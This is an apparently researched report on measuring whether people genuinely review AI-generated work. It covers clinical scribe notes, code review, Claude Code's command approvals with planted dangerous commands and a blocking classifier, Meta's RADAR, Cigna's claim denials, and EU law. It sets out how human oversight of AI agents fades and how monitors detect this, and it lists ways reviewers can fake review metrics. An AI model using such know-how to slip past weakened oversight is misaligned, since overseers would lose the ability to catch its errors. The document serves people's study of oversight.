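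To fit the model, a program starts with a rough guess at each group's typical time, say 15 and 80 seconds. For every note, it calculates the probability that the note belongs to each group. It then recalculates each group's typical time and spread, weighting each note by that probability, and recalculates *p* as the average probability that a note was skimmed. It repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing.

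Suppose the program finds that 40% of Dr Carter's notes belong to a group centred on 10 seconds and the rest to a group centred on 90, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3 respectively on the logarithmic scale. A note open for 30 seconds then has a 97% chance of being a skim, which falls to 71% at 35 seconds and 25% at 40. These probabilities depend on how often she skims. In her first quarter, when *p* was 5%, a 35-second note would have had only a 16% chance of being a skim. The model is therefore much better at estimating the share of skimmed notes than at classifying any single one.

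In 2005, Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong introduced response time effort, the share of questions on which a student's time is above the threshold. The equivalent for Dr Carter is the share of her notes that stay open longer than the threshold, which falls from 95% to 60%. Some unread notes stay open during phone calls, so this share is an upper limit on her coverage, but a fall in it is still informative if her phone habits haven't changed.

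Test researchers can also check their method by measuring how often rapid guesses are right. On questions with four options, the rate should be about a quarter, and if it is much higher, the threshold has counted real attempts as guesses. A clinic should run the equivalent check on its fast group, where the catch rate for planted errors should be close to zero.

The mixture model finds two groups whenever the analyst specifies two. A physician who writes short follow-up notes and long first-visit notes has two groups of times even if she reads every word. Dividing each time by the length of the note removes much of this difference. The analyst should also fit a model with a single group, and accept the second group only if it improves the fit by more than its extra parameters would by chance. If a physician reads only the plan of some notes, those times would form a third group at around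 20 seconds, which a two-group model would merge with the others.

### Finding when the change happened

The clinic should look for changes in one physician at a time. If Dr Carter's coverage falls from 95% to 60% while nine other physicians with the same number of notes stay at 95%, the clinic's coverage falls only to 91.5%, which looks minor.

With about 77 notes a week and 5% of them skimmed, chance alone will move Dr Carter's weekly share of skims between roughly 0 and 10%. A run of slightly high weeks is therefore much stronger evidence of a change than a single high week. Factories have used a running total, called a CUSUM chart, to detect such runs since the 1950s. The analyst picks a level that ordinary weeks seldom exceed, here 10%. Each week she adds the amount by which the share exceeds that level, or subtracts the shortfall, keeping the total at or above zero. An alarm goes off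 when the total passes a limit, here 25 percentage points.

| Week | Notes skimmed | Above or below 10% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 7% | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5% | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 13% | +3 | 3 |
| 5 | 9% | −1 | 2 |
| 6 | 18% | +8 | 10 |
| 7 | 21% | +11 | 21 |
| 8 | 19% | +9 | 30 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off in week 8, about a month after the habit began to change. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but give more false alarms. Ten physicians watched for a year produce 520 weekly figures, so even rare false alarms will occur occasionally. The clinic should respond to an alarm by planting some errors in drafts or rereading some notes before drawing conclusions.

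If the clinic only looks at the logs afterwards, the analyst can search for the date of a change. She tries every week as a possible change point, averages the weeks before and after it, and keeps the split that leaves the least scatter around the two averages. The best split always fits better than no split, even in pure noise, so she shuffles the weeks into random order a few thousand times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a split as good as the real one. If that happens in fewer than one shuffle in a hundred, chance is a poor explanation. A gradual slide like Dr Carter's has no single date, but the method will still put one somewhere in the middle.

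The date of a change helps to find its cause. If all ten physicians start signing faster in the same week, the likely reason is something they share, such as a new version of the scribe or a new screen layout. If only Dr Carter speeds up, the reason probably lies with her or her patients.

### What to hold constant

Several ordinary changes at a clinic can produce the same pattern as spot-checking.

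| What changes | Why it can look like spot-checking | What the clinic can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Better drafts need fewer edits | Notes drafted by the same version of the scribe |
| Document type | Short follow-up notes take less time than first visits | Seconds per 100 words, within one type of note |
| Workload | A quieter month leaves more windows open for longer, so the next busy month looks hasty | Weeks with similar numbers of notes |
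| Experience | She learns the scribe's layout and finds the plan faster | Physicians with the same number of months on the tool |

Controlling for workload or experience can hide a decline in checking, because either can be the reason people stop reading. If Dr Carter skips notes only when she has more than 20 to sign, comparing equally busy days would show no change in her checking, but she would miss more errors as busy days became more common. The clinic should use all of her notes to find out whether she is missing more errors, and hold workload constant only when it wants to know why.

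The mix of people and projects can matter as much as any of these. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures the share of merged pull requests that at least one person other than the author formally reviewed. It covers 224 organisations that develop AI, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Among contributors it calls fleet operators, who presumably run many coding agents at once, the reviewed share was about 50% in early 2024 and later fell below 30%. In a constant panel of active repositories, the quarterly median fell only to 40%. About half of the apparent decline therefore came from changes in which repositories were active, and the other half looks like a real fall in review.

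Reviewers looked at AI-assisted pull requests less often than at others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

### A company that doubled its output

Many figures about unreviewed AI code describe a single moment, so they can't show whether review used to be more thorough. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of coding agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, though the paper notes that maintainers may read a change without leaving a trace. In *On Autopilot* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI help had no review or comment from anyone else.

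The best evidence of change over time comes from one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times.

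| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| With an automated review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful reviews and to have handled the extra work with quick approvals.

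There are some reasons to doubt that reviewers had less to say because the pull requests had improved. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and larger changes usually attract more comments. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, so a manager watching only that rate would have seen no sign that reviewers were becoming more lenient. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. Review became less thorough for all code, which fits a shortage of time better than special trust in AI.

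The overall delay at this company fell in early 2026 because more changes skipped careful human review, which hid the fact that carefully reviewed changes were still taking longer than before. The 90th percentile of the time from first commit to merge or closure, which the slowest tenth of pull requests exceed, rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then came down in early 2026. Among pull requests with a commented review, the same figure peaked near 114 hours and then stayed around 73, above its earlier level of about 63.

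The quality figures are reassuring but limited. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. In the week after an AI-written change, its author opened a bug fix in the same repository about 5 percentage points more often than after other changes. But authors also opened new features about 5 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than doing extra repair work. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that reverts and quick fixes miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Some errors can also go unnoticed for months, particularly if fewer people read the code.

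This is strong evidence that recorded human review declined, because the records cover the whole company for more than two years and the researchers removed reviews by bots. It is weaker evidence about how carefully people read, because a silent approval may follow a careful reading and the study didn't plant errors to see whether reviewers caught them. The trend figures are also descriptive, and the group of reviewers grew by half, so some of the extra silent approvals may come from new reviewers who never commented much. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically, so part of the decline in human review was deliberate.

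### Unreviewed merges in vendor data

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) has a much larger sample, with two years of data from 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams. Faros, which sells software that analyses engineering teams, compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%, and the median time in review rose by 441.5%.

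Faros takes its review times from systems like Jira, in which teams track the status of their tasks, so they include the time a change spends waiting in a queue. This probably explains why review times were five times as long even though reviewers skipped more changes. The same overload would be expected to cause both long queues and unreviewed merges. The figures don't measure how long anyone spent reading.

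The 31.3% rise in merges without review is hard to interpret because Faros doesn't give a starting level. The share could have risen from about 3% to 4%, or from 30% to 39%. It's also unclear whether the 31.3% refers to the number of unreviewed merges or their share of all merges. If it refers to the number, part of the rise reflects more work, because merges per developer rose by 16.2%. The share would then have risen by only about 13%. Since AI use mostly grows over time, comparing the quarters with the lowest and highest AI use also picks up anything else that changed at these companies.

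The same report contains an example of an acceptance rate that rose for reasons unrelated to checking. The share of AI-generated code that developers accept was 20% in Faros' previous report and 60% in this one. The two data sets differ, and Faros attributes much of the rise to coding agents that apply their changes directly, so developers no longer have to accept each suggestion.

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, interprets the unreviewed merges as drift in the strict sense, because "nobody chose it". On this account, reviewers couldn't keep up, so code began to merge unread and this became normal. That is plausible for many teams, but Faros' figures don't show which teams had a policy on merging without review. A team that chose to merge documentation changes without review would also add to the 31.3%. Osmani also warns that Faros has a commercial interest in the findings.

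### Approving commands one by one

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command. Users can turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises steadily with experience.

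Growing trust fits this pattern well, but there are other explanations. Anthropic notes that some users may be setting up the product to their preferences, since the default requires approval for everything. People who reach hundreds of sessions may also have been more willing to let the agent run from the start. Testing whether they were would require comparing the same people's early and late sessions.

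Unlike Dr Carter's slide, turning off approval is a change of setting, so the log records exactly when the person stopped checking each command. A user who leaves the setting alone and clicks "approve" on everything has the same coverage but looks like a careful reviewer in the log.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of single permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't show this, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

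The company's test with planted dangerous commands is much better evidence. Hyrax's *Claude Code auto mode default August 14* reports that testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. Some of the fall in the testers' rate may be because the people who reached 50 requests differed from those who stopped earlier.

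This decline would barely have changed the approval rate. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% raises the approval rate by about 0.01 percentage points. Anthropic published these results while making its automatic mode the default for most plans, so they support a product decision. But the design uses known errors and counts how many are caught, so it can distinguish people who stop checking from commands that get safer, which the approval rate can't. The main limit is that it shows attention fading within a session, which is much shorter than the year over which Dr Carter changed.

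### The missing studies of clinicians

No published study seems to have tracked the same clinicians' edits to AI drafts for many months while also checking the drafts' quality. The pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* lasted two months and reported no trend. The ten-month New York study of patient messages tracked how often staff started from a draft, and the prompts changed during the study.

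The UC Davis team proposes tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes over time as an early sign of "changes in physician vigilance". Those shares alone aren't enough, because the share of unedited notes would also rise if the scribe improved. The team also plans to combine the vendor's figures with physicians' own ratings of the drafts, which took a median of 38 seconds each to enter. Ratings could show whether the drafts had improved, but they should come from someone other than the reviewing physician, because a physician who has stopped noticing errors will report fewer of them.

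A useful study could be fairly small. Researchers could save the scribe's drafts for 30 physicians for a year, record each change of model version, plant a few errors every month and have second readers check a sample each quarter, which would be the main expense.

### Choosing what to leave unread

Dr Carter skipped notes without any plan, so the examples so far assumed that errors were as common in the notes she skipped as in those she read. A clinic can catch more errors in the same number of notes if it chooses which ones to skip. Suppose it lets physicians sign simple follow-up notes unread when the visit changed no medication. These make up 400 of Dr Carter's 1,000 notes but contain only 10 of the 100 errors. She reads the other 600, which contain 90 errors, and catches 72. This leaves 28 errors uncaught, compared with 52 when she skipped notes at random with the same 60% coverage,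 and 24 when she read almost everything.

If the clinic spread planted errors evenly over all her notes, she would catch only 48% of them, though she catches 72% of the real ones. Planted errors should be as common in each type of note as real errors are, or the test will make sensible spot-checking look like neglect.

Meta does this kind of triage on a very large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without human review. Meta built it because changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, the average change had roughly doubled in size, and reviewers were getting to fewer changes within 24 hours.

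For changes written by an AI system, RADAR works in steps, and a change that fails any step goes to a person.

1. Fixed rules exclude some changes altogether, for example those to open-source code or to code covered by financial reporting law. The source of the change also needs a good record. One category of AI-written changes must have caused no incident in the past 60 days and have few reverts.
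2. A model estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident. For trusted sources, the safest 50% of changes qualify, and for others the safest 20%.
3. A language model reads the change. It must find only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code, and be confident of this at a level of at least 8 out of 10.
4. The approved change waits for a set period before it joins the main code, and a person can still reject it during that time.

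Changes by human authors go through a similar process with a stricter default limit, the safest 5%.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, up to 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of changes outside the system.

Those ratios don't show that RADAR reviews better than people, since it only gets changes that already look safe. Meta's description of its risk model suggests how large this effect can be. In one example, the model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, so a flagged change is about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one before anyone reviews either. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. A better comparison would send a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers and count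 the incidents in both groups.

Experts at Meta also examined the incidents by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. The experts were employees judging in hindsight, but they asked the right question, which is how many errors escaped because nobody read the change.

RADAR is much easier to audit than Dr Carter's habit. Meta wrote down the rules before anyone skipped reviewing a change, and a log can record that the system approved it, whereas Dr Carter's log records that she approved all 1,000 of her notes. Meta can also pause automatic approval for a category of changes that causes an incident. When it relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, the decision had a date, so Meta could track its effects. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go without human review and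 to monitor the code that people no longer read. At the company they studied, careful review was declining before automatic approvals began, so the same records reflect both the decline and the new policy. Anyone who wants to separate the two needs the dates of the policy decisions as well as the log.

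## Using the measures to manage reviewers and to prove review took place

An organisation can use these measures to monitor a service, to judge the people who review for it, or to prove to a court or regulator that a person really made a decision. They work best for monitoring, because nobody gains much by distorting them. Once someone's pay or a lawsuit depends on a figure, people have a reason to produce that figure without reading the drafts.

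### Monitoring a service

The UC Davis team has published no results from its proposed tracking of heavily edited and unedited notes, and its pilot suggests that the tracking will be hard to carry out. The team asked 31 physicians to assess 20 drafts each, 620 in all, and received 356 assessments despite regular reminders. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* acknowledges that the need for human review might impede long-term monitoring.

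Capio, a health care provider in Sweden, already has such monitoring. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (2026) describes the controls on Capio's scribe, which Tandem Health makes. Clinicians can't move a draft into the medical record until a mandatory review period has passed, and the software restricts entering large blocks of unreviewed text. Site managers can see edit rates and transfer rates (how often clinicians move drafts into the record). Monthly audits check for invented statements and omissions.

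Clinicians in the study generated 376,596 notes between April 2024 and October 2025, and 138,196 of them (37%) had no recorded edits. The unedited share was 42.4% in each clinician's first two months and 41.2% after that, and the median editing time was about 84 seconds in both periods. Both shares are above 37%, so they were probably calculated from a different set of notes or averaged differently.

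Clinicians at Capio therefore didn't start approving more drafts unedited as they got used to the scribe. That is mildly reassuring, but the figures can't show how many drafts they approved without reading. The researchers note that a clinician who left a draft unedited may have accepted it as it was, moved it into the record and edited it there, or abandoned it and written her own. Transfer data for individual notes would separate the abandoned notes from the others, but the researchers didn't receive it. Some of the researchers work for Tandem Health or Capio, though the statistician had no tie to the vendor.

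Editing time is also unsuitable for this purpose because, like the measure in the Virginia emergency departments, it misses any reading before the first edit and doesn't cover unedited notes.

The published results don't include the findings of the site managers or the monthly audits. A hospital that wanted to copy Capio's system would need to know how often managers noticed an unusual edit rate, what they did about it, and whether audits confirmed that reviewers were missing errors. Second readings may also be difficult, because the system doesn't store the audio.

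### Scores for individual reviewers

Suppose Dr Carter's clinic sets a target of 60 seconds per note, averaged over the day. If a full reading takes 90 seconds and a skim takes 10, she meets the target exactly by reading ten of her 16 notes and skimming the other six, so the clinic has unintentionally told her to skim more than a third of them.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Targets meant to encourage careful review have the same weakness, because reviewers can meet each one by doing something easier than reading.

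| What the clinic rewards | A cheap way to get it |
|---|---|
| Long time on document | Open several notes at once and go to lunch |
| Long active time | Scroll now and then during a phone call |
| Low acceptance rate | Reword one phrase in every note |
| High edit distance | Move a paragraph or cut template text |
| Many sources opened | Click on the first few lines of each note |
| Few later corrections | Leave old mistakes alone |
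| High catch rate on planted errors | Check only for the kinds of error the clinic plants |

The Harbour clinic shows how little time the substitutes for review take. Errors appear in 400 of its 2,000 monthly drafts, so a manager might reasonably expect physicians to change at least 400, but they change only 100. They could reach 400 by rewording a phrase in 300 other notes, which at five seconds each would take the whole clinic 25 minutes a month. Reading the 1,375 notes they now sign unread would take about 29 hours. If they choose the rewording, the acceptance rate falls to 80%, the same as under perfect review, but 300 wrong notes still go out.

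A quota of rejections does more damage, because it can force reviewers to reject good drafts. If a scribe is wrong in 5% of drafts and the clinic expects physicians to reject 10%, even a physician who catches every error has to reject some sound drafts. She then has to write those notes herself, which takes time she could have spent checking others.

Individual scores also reflect differences in people's work. At Capio, editing took about twice as long on a mobile device as on a desktop, and notes from digital contacts took 62% less time to edit than notes from in-person visits. A manager who ranked clinicians by editing time would partly be ranking them by their devices and by how many patients they saw in person.

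Meta's use of Eyeball Time as a guardrail avoids most of this. The company uses the figure to decide whether a tool goes ahead and compares groups of thousands, so a developer gains nothing by leaving a code change open. Aggregation isn't complete protection, though, because a department head whose bonus depended on her department's average review time could ask everyone to leave their windows open.

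Individual records can still help start an inquiry. If one physician signs a third of her notes below the reading floor for several months, the clinic has good reason to reread a sample of them and ask her about the pattern. It should base any judgement on the errors that turn up, since she may have read the notes somewhere the software doesn't record.

Staff have reasonable objections to even this much monitoring. American hospitals keep audit logs to protect patients' privacy. Assessing employees is a different purpose, and the employees may not know about it. European data-protection law requires employers to collect personal data for specified purposes and to keep no more than they need. The logs also create a legal risk for physicians. If a patient sues over a wrong dose, a log showing that the physician signed after 12 seconds will count against her, while a colleague at a hospital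 without such logs won't have that record used against her.

An employer can reply that it is responsible for the errors and can't supervise work it never looks at. The records also already exist, and they may show careful review by a physician as easily as careless review. These are good arguments for monitoring review, but monitoring doesn't require a permanent score for each person. A hospital can publish figures by department, tell staff what it collects, and open an individual's records only after a stated trigger, such as a run of very short approvals. Capio's study handled research data in roughly this way, giving analysts pseudonymised data and never revealing the clinicians' identities to them.

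### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The best-known dispute over review times concerns insurance claims. In March 2023, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

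Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs, to approve the denial. Former employees said that the directors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

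A denial that comes from matching codes raises the same question of proof as an AI draft, because in both cases a machine proposes an outcome and a named person approves it.

An average this low is informative if it's accurate, even though averages usually hide a lot, as Dr Carter's did. At 240 words a minute, 1.2 seconds is enough to read about five words. All 300,000 reviews together would have taken 100 hours. If a proper look at a claim takes at least 30 seconds, at most 4% of the claims can have had one, even if the doctors spent no time on the rest. In general, the share of cases that took at least *t* seconds can't exceed the average time in seconds divided by *t*.

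The records were also used to score reviewers. ProPublica reported that medical directors received a monthly spreadsheet showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. One director had denied 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. But a monthly report on speed gives reviewers a reason to be quick, and nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that the spreadsheet also counted wrong denials.

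Cigna has defended the process in public and in court. In a press release three days after patients sued in July 2023, Cigna (2023) called the reporting an inaccurate portrayal. According to its published account, PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Cigna also says that it pays 94% of the claims automatically, that medical directors review the mismatches, and that the software only matches codes, without algorithms or AI.

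The company's strongest argument is that a short review isn't suspicious when the doctor has little to check. If a vitamin D test is covered only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists none of them, the doctor may need only the two codes, because the medical thinking was done when Cigna wrote the coverage policy.

That argument assumes the codes contain all the information needed to judge a claim, and sometimes they don't. One patient in ProPublica's report, himself a physician, had a $350 vitamin D test that confirmed a deficiency. Cigna denied the claim, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Such cases are weak evidence of how often the process goes wrong, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Independent doctors could measure this better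 by rereading a random sample of the denied claims.

The patients' lawsuit is in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but let some patients continue with two others. These allege that Cigna breached its duty to act in members' interests under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and that it violated California's law against unfair competition.

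Some of the plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used the system. Drozd disagreed, writing that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", contrary to the plain language of the plan, Courthouse News reported. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

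The judge decided part of the case on a more ordinary record, Cigna's denial letters. Cigna's medical officer testified in writing that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient. Three of the six plaintiffs had no such letters and offered no evidence against her account, so the judge found that PxDx had not been used on their insurance claims and removed them from the two surviving legal claims. The letters were good evidence because Cigna sends one after every PxDx denial, regardless of who reviews the claim or how carefully.

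The parties still disagree about the central figure, the 1.2-second average. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers wrote that the average is inaccurate and doesn't support the patients' case, and that evidence gathered before trial would show this. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an algorithm, though it admitted using the process on some claims from two of the remaining patients.

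That evidence is now nearly complete. Cigna has produced almost 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed on 24 August. They proposed to question the last company representative in mid-October 2026 and to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Only two named plaintiffs remain after the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), and a similar case is pending in Connecticut. In the filings so far, no judge has decided whether the average is right or what it would prove.

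### Meaningful involvement in data-protection law

Whether a person really made a decision also matters under European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan would usually have such an effect, while most clinic notes and code changes would not. A company is outside the rule if it can show that a person really decided, so it has a strong interest in proving review.

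Guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities finalized in 2018 require more than a token gesture from a human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result doesn't count as a human decision-maker.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office takes the same approach in its guidance on AI, with more detail on evidence. It advises organisations to analyse how often and why reviewers accept or reject the system's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't show that they genuinely assessed it, their decisions may count in law as solely automated. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since put the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into statute.

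The British guidance therefore treats override rates as a warning sign, but neither text sets a minimum override rate or review time. A fixed override rate would have the same fault as a quota of rejections. The useful part of the British test is its second condition, that the reviewer can demonstrate a genuine assessment. A record of why she agreed with a difficult case, or the share of planted errors she caught, would be better evidence of that than a count of overrides.

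Courts have also put the burden on the company. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case from drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Uber argued that its employees had been involved in the decisions, but the court found their part little more than symbolic.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Under Article 14, whoever builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it's in use. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

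Article 26 applies to deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor how the system works and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

Neither article requires a measure of review depth. A hospital could give a well-trained physician every power on the list and still not know whether she reads the drafts. The Act comes closest to checking the reviewer in its rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. That resembles a second reading of every case, which would be far too expensive for clinic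 notes.

Many AI drafting tools will also fall outside the high-risk rules. Capio's scribe is a class I medical device, the lowest-risk class under EU law. Medical devices generally become high-risk under the Act only if an outside body has to assess them. Most class I devices don't need that assessment, so the scribe is probably exempt. Software that monitors the reviewers could be covered, because the Act's high-risk list includes AI systems that evaluate workers' performance, though a simple count of short approvals would probably not qualify as an AI system.

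The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

### Should there be a published minimum review time?

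The law sets no numerical threshold, but a regulator could publish one, such as at least 30 seconds of review for each denied insurance claim. The main argument for a threshold is that anyone could check compliance from the logs. Signing a batch of 50 denials in ten seconds would clearly be unlawful, and nobody would have to litigate for years over what an average review time means.

A minimum review time would also help reviewers who want to be careful. A doctor whose manager complains about her speed could point to the rule, and the company would have to hire enough doctors to meet it. At 30 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 2,500 hours instead of 100. The cost would not be unreasonable. If the doctor earned $150 an hour, each review would cost $1.25, and former employees told ProPublica that the tests in question typically cost a few hundred dollars.

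The main argument against a minimum time is that people can wait without reading. A reviewer who plans to approve a claim regardless can open it, look at her phone for 30 seconds and click. If the rule doesn't require her to open claims one at a time, she can open 50 and wait once. Software that enforces the wait, as Capio's seems to, also prevents the very short times that would be evidence of this. Every approval then meets the minimum, including those by people who have stopped reading, and the company can show a court a log with no suspiciously short times. A regulator could look for approvals that cluster just after the wait ends, but some of those would be from careful people who had finished early.

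A single number also can't suit every document and reviewer, and the same is true of a single minimum reading time. Forcing a delay on an urgent message could do harm.

Most of the benefit would remain if the minimum reading time were a reporting rule instead of a lock. The regulator would publish a minimum based on the length of the text, and organisations would report the share of approvals that fell below it. Staff could still sign quickly when they had a reason to. If managers punished short times, people would learn to wait out this minimum too, so the figures should cover departments and not individuals. The regulator could then ask for second readings wherever the share was high, and also at some places where it was low, in case staff there were only waiting out the minimum.
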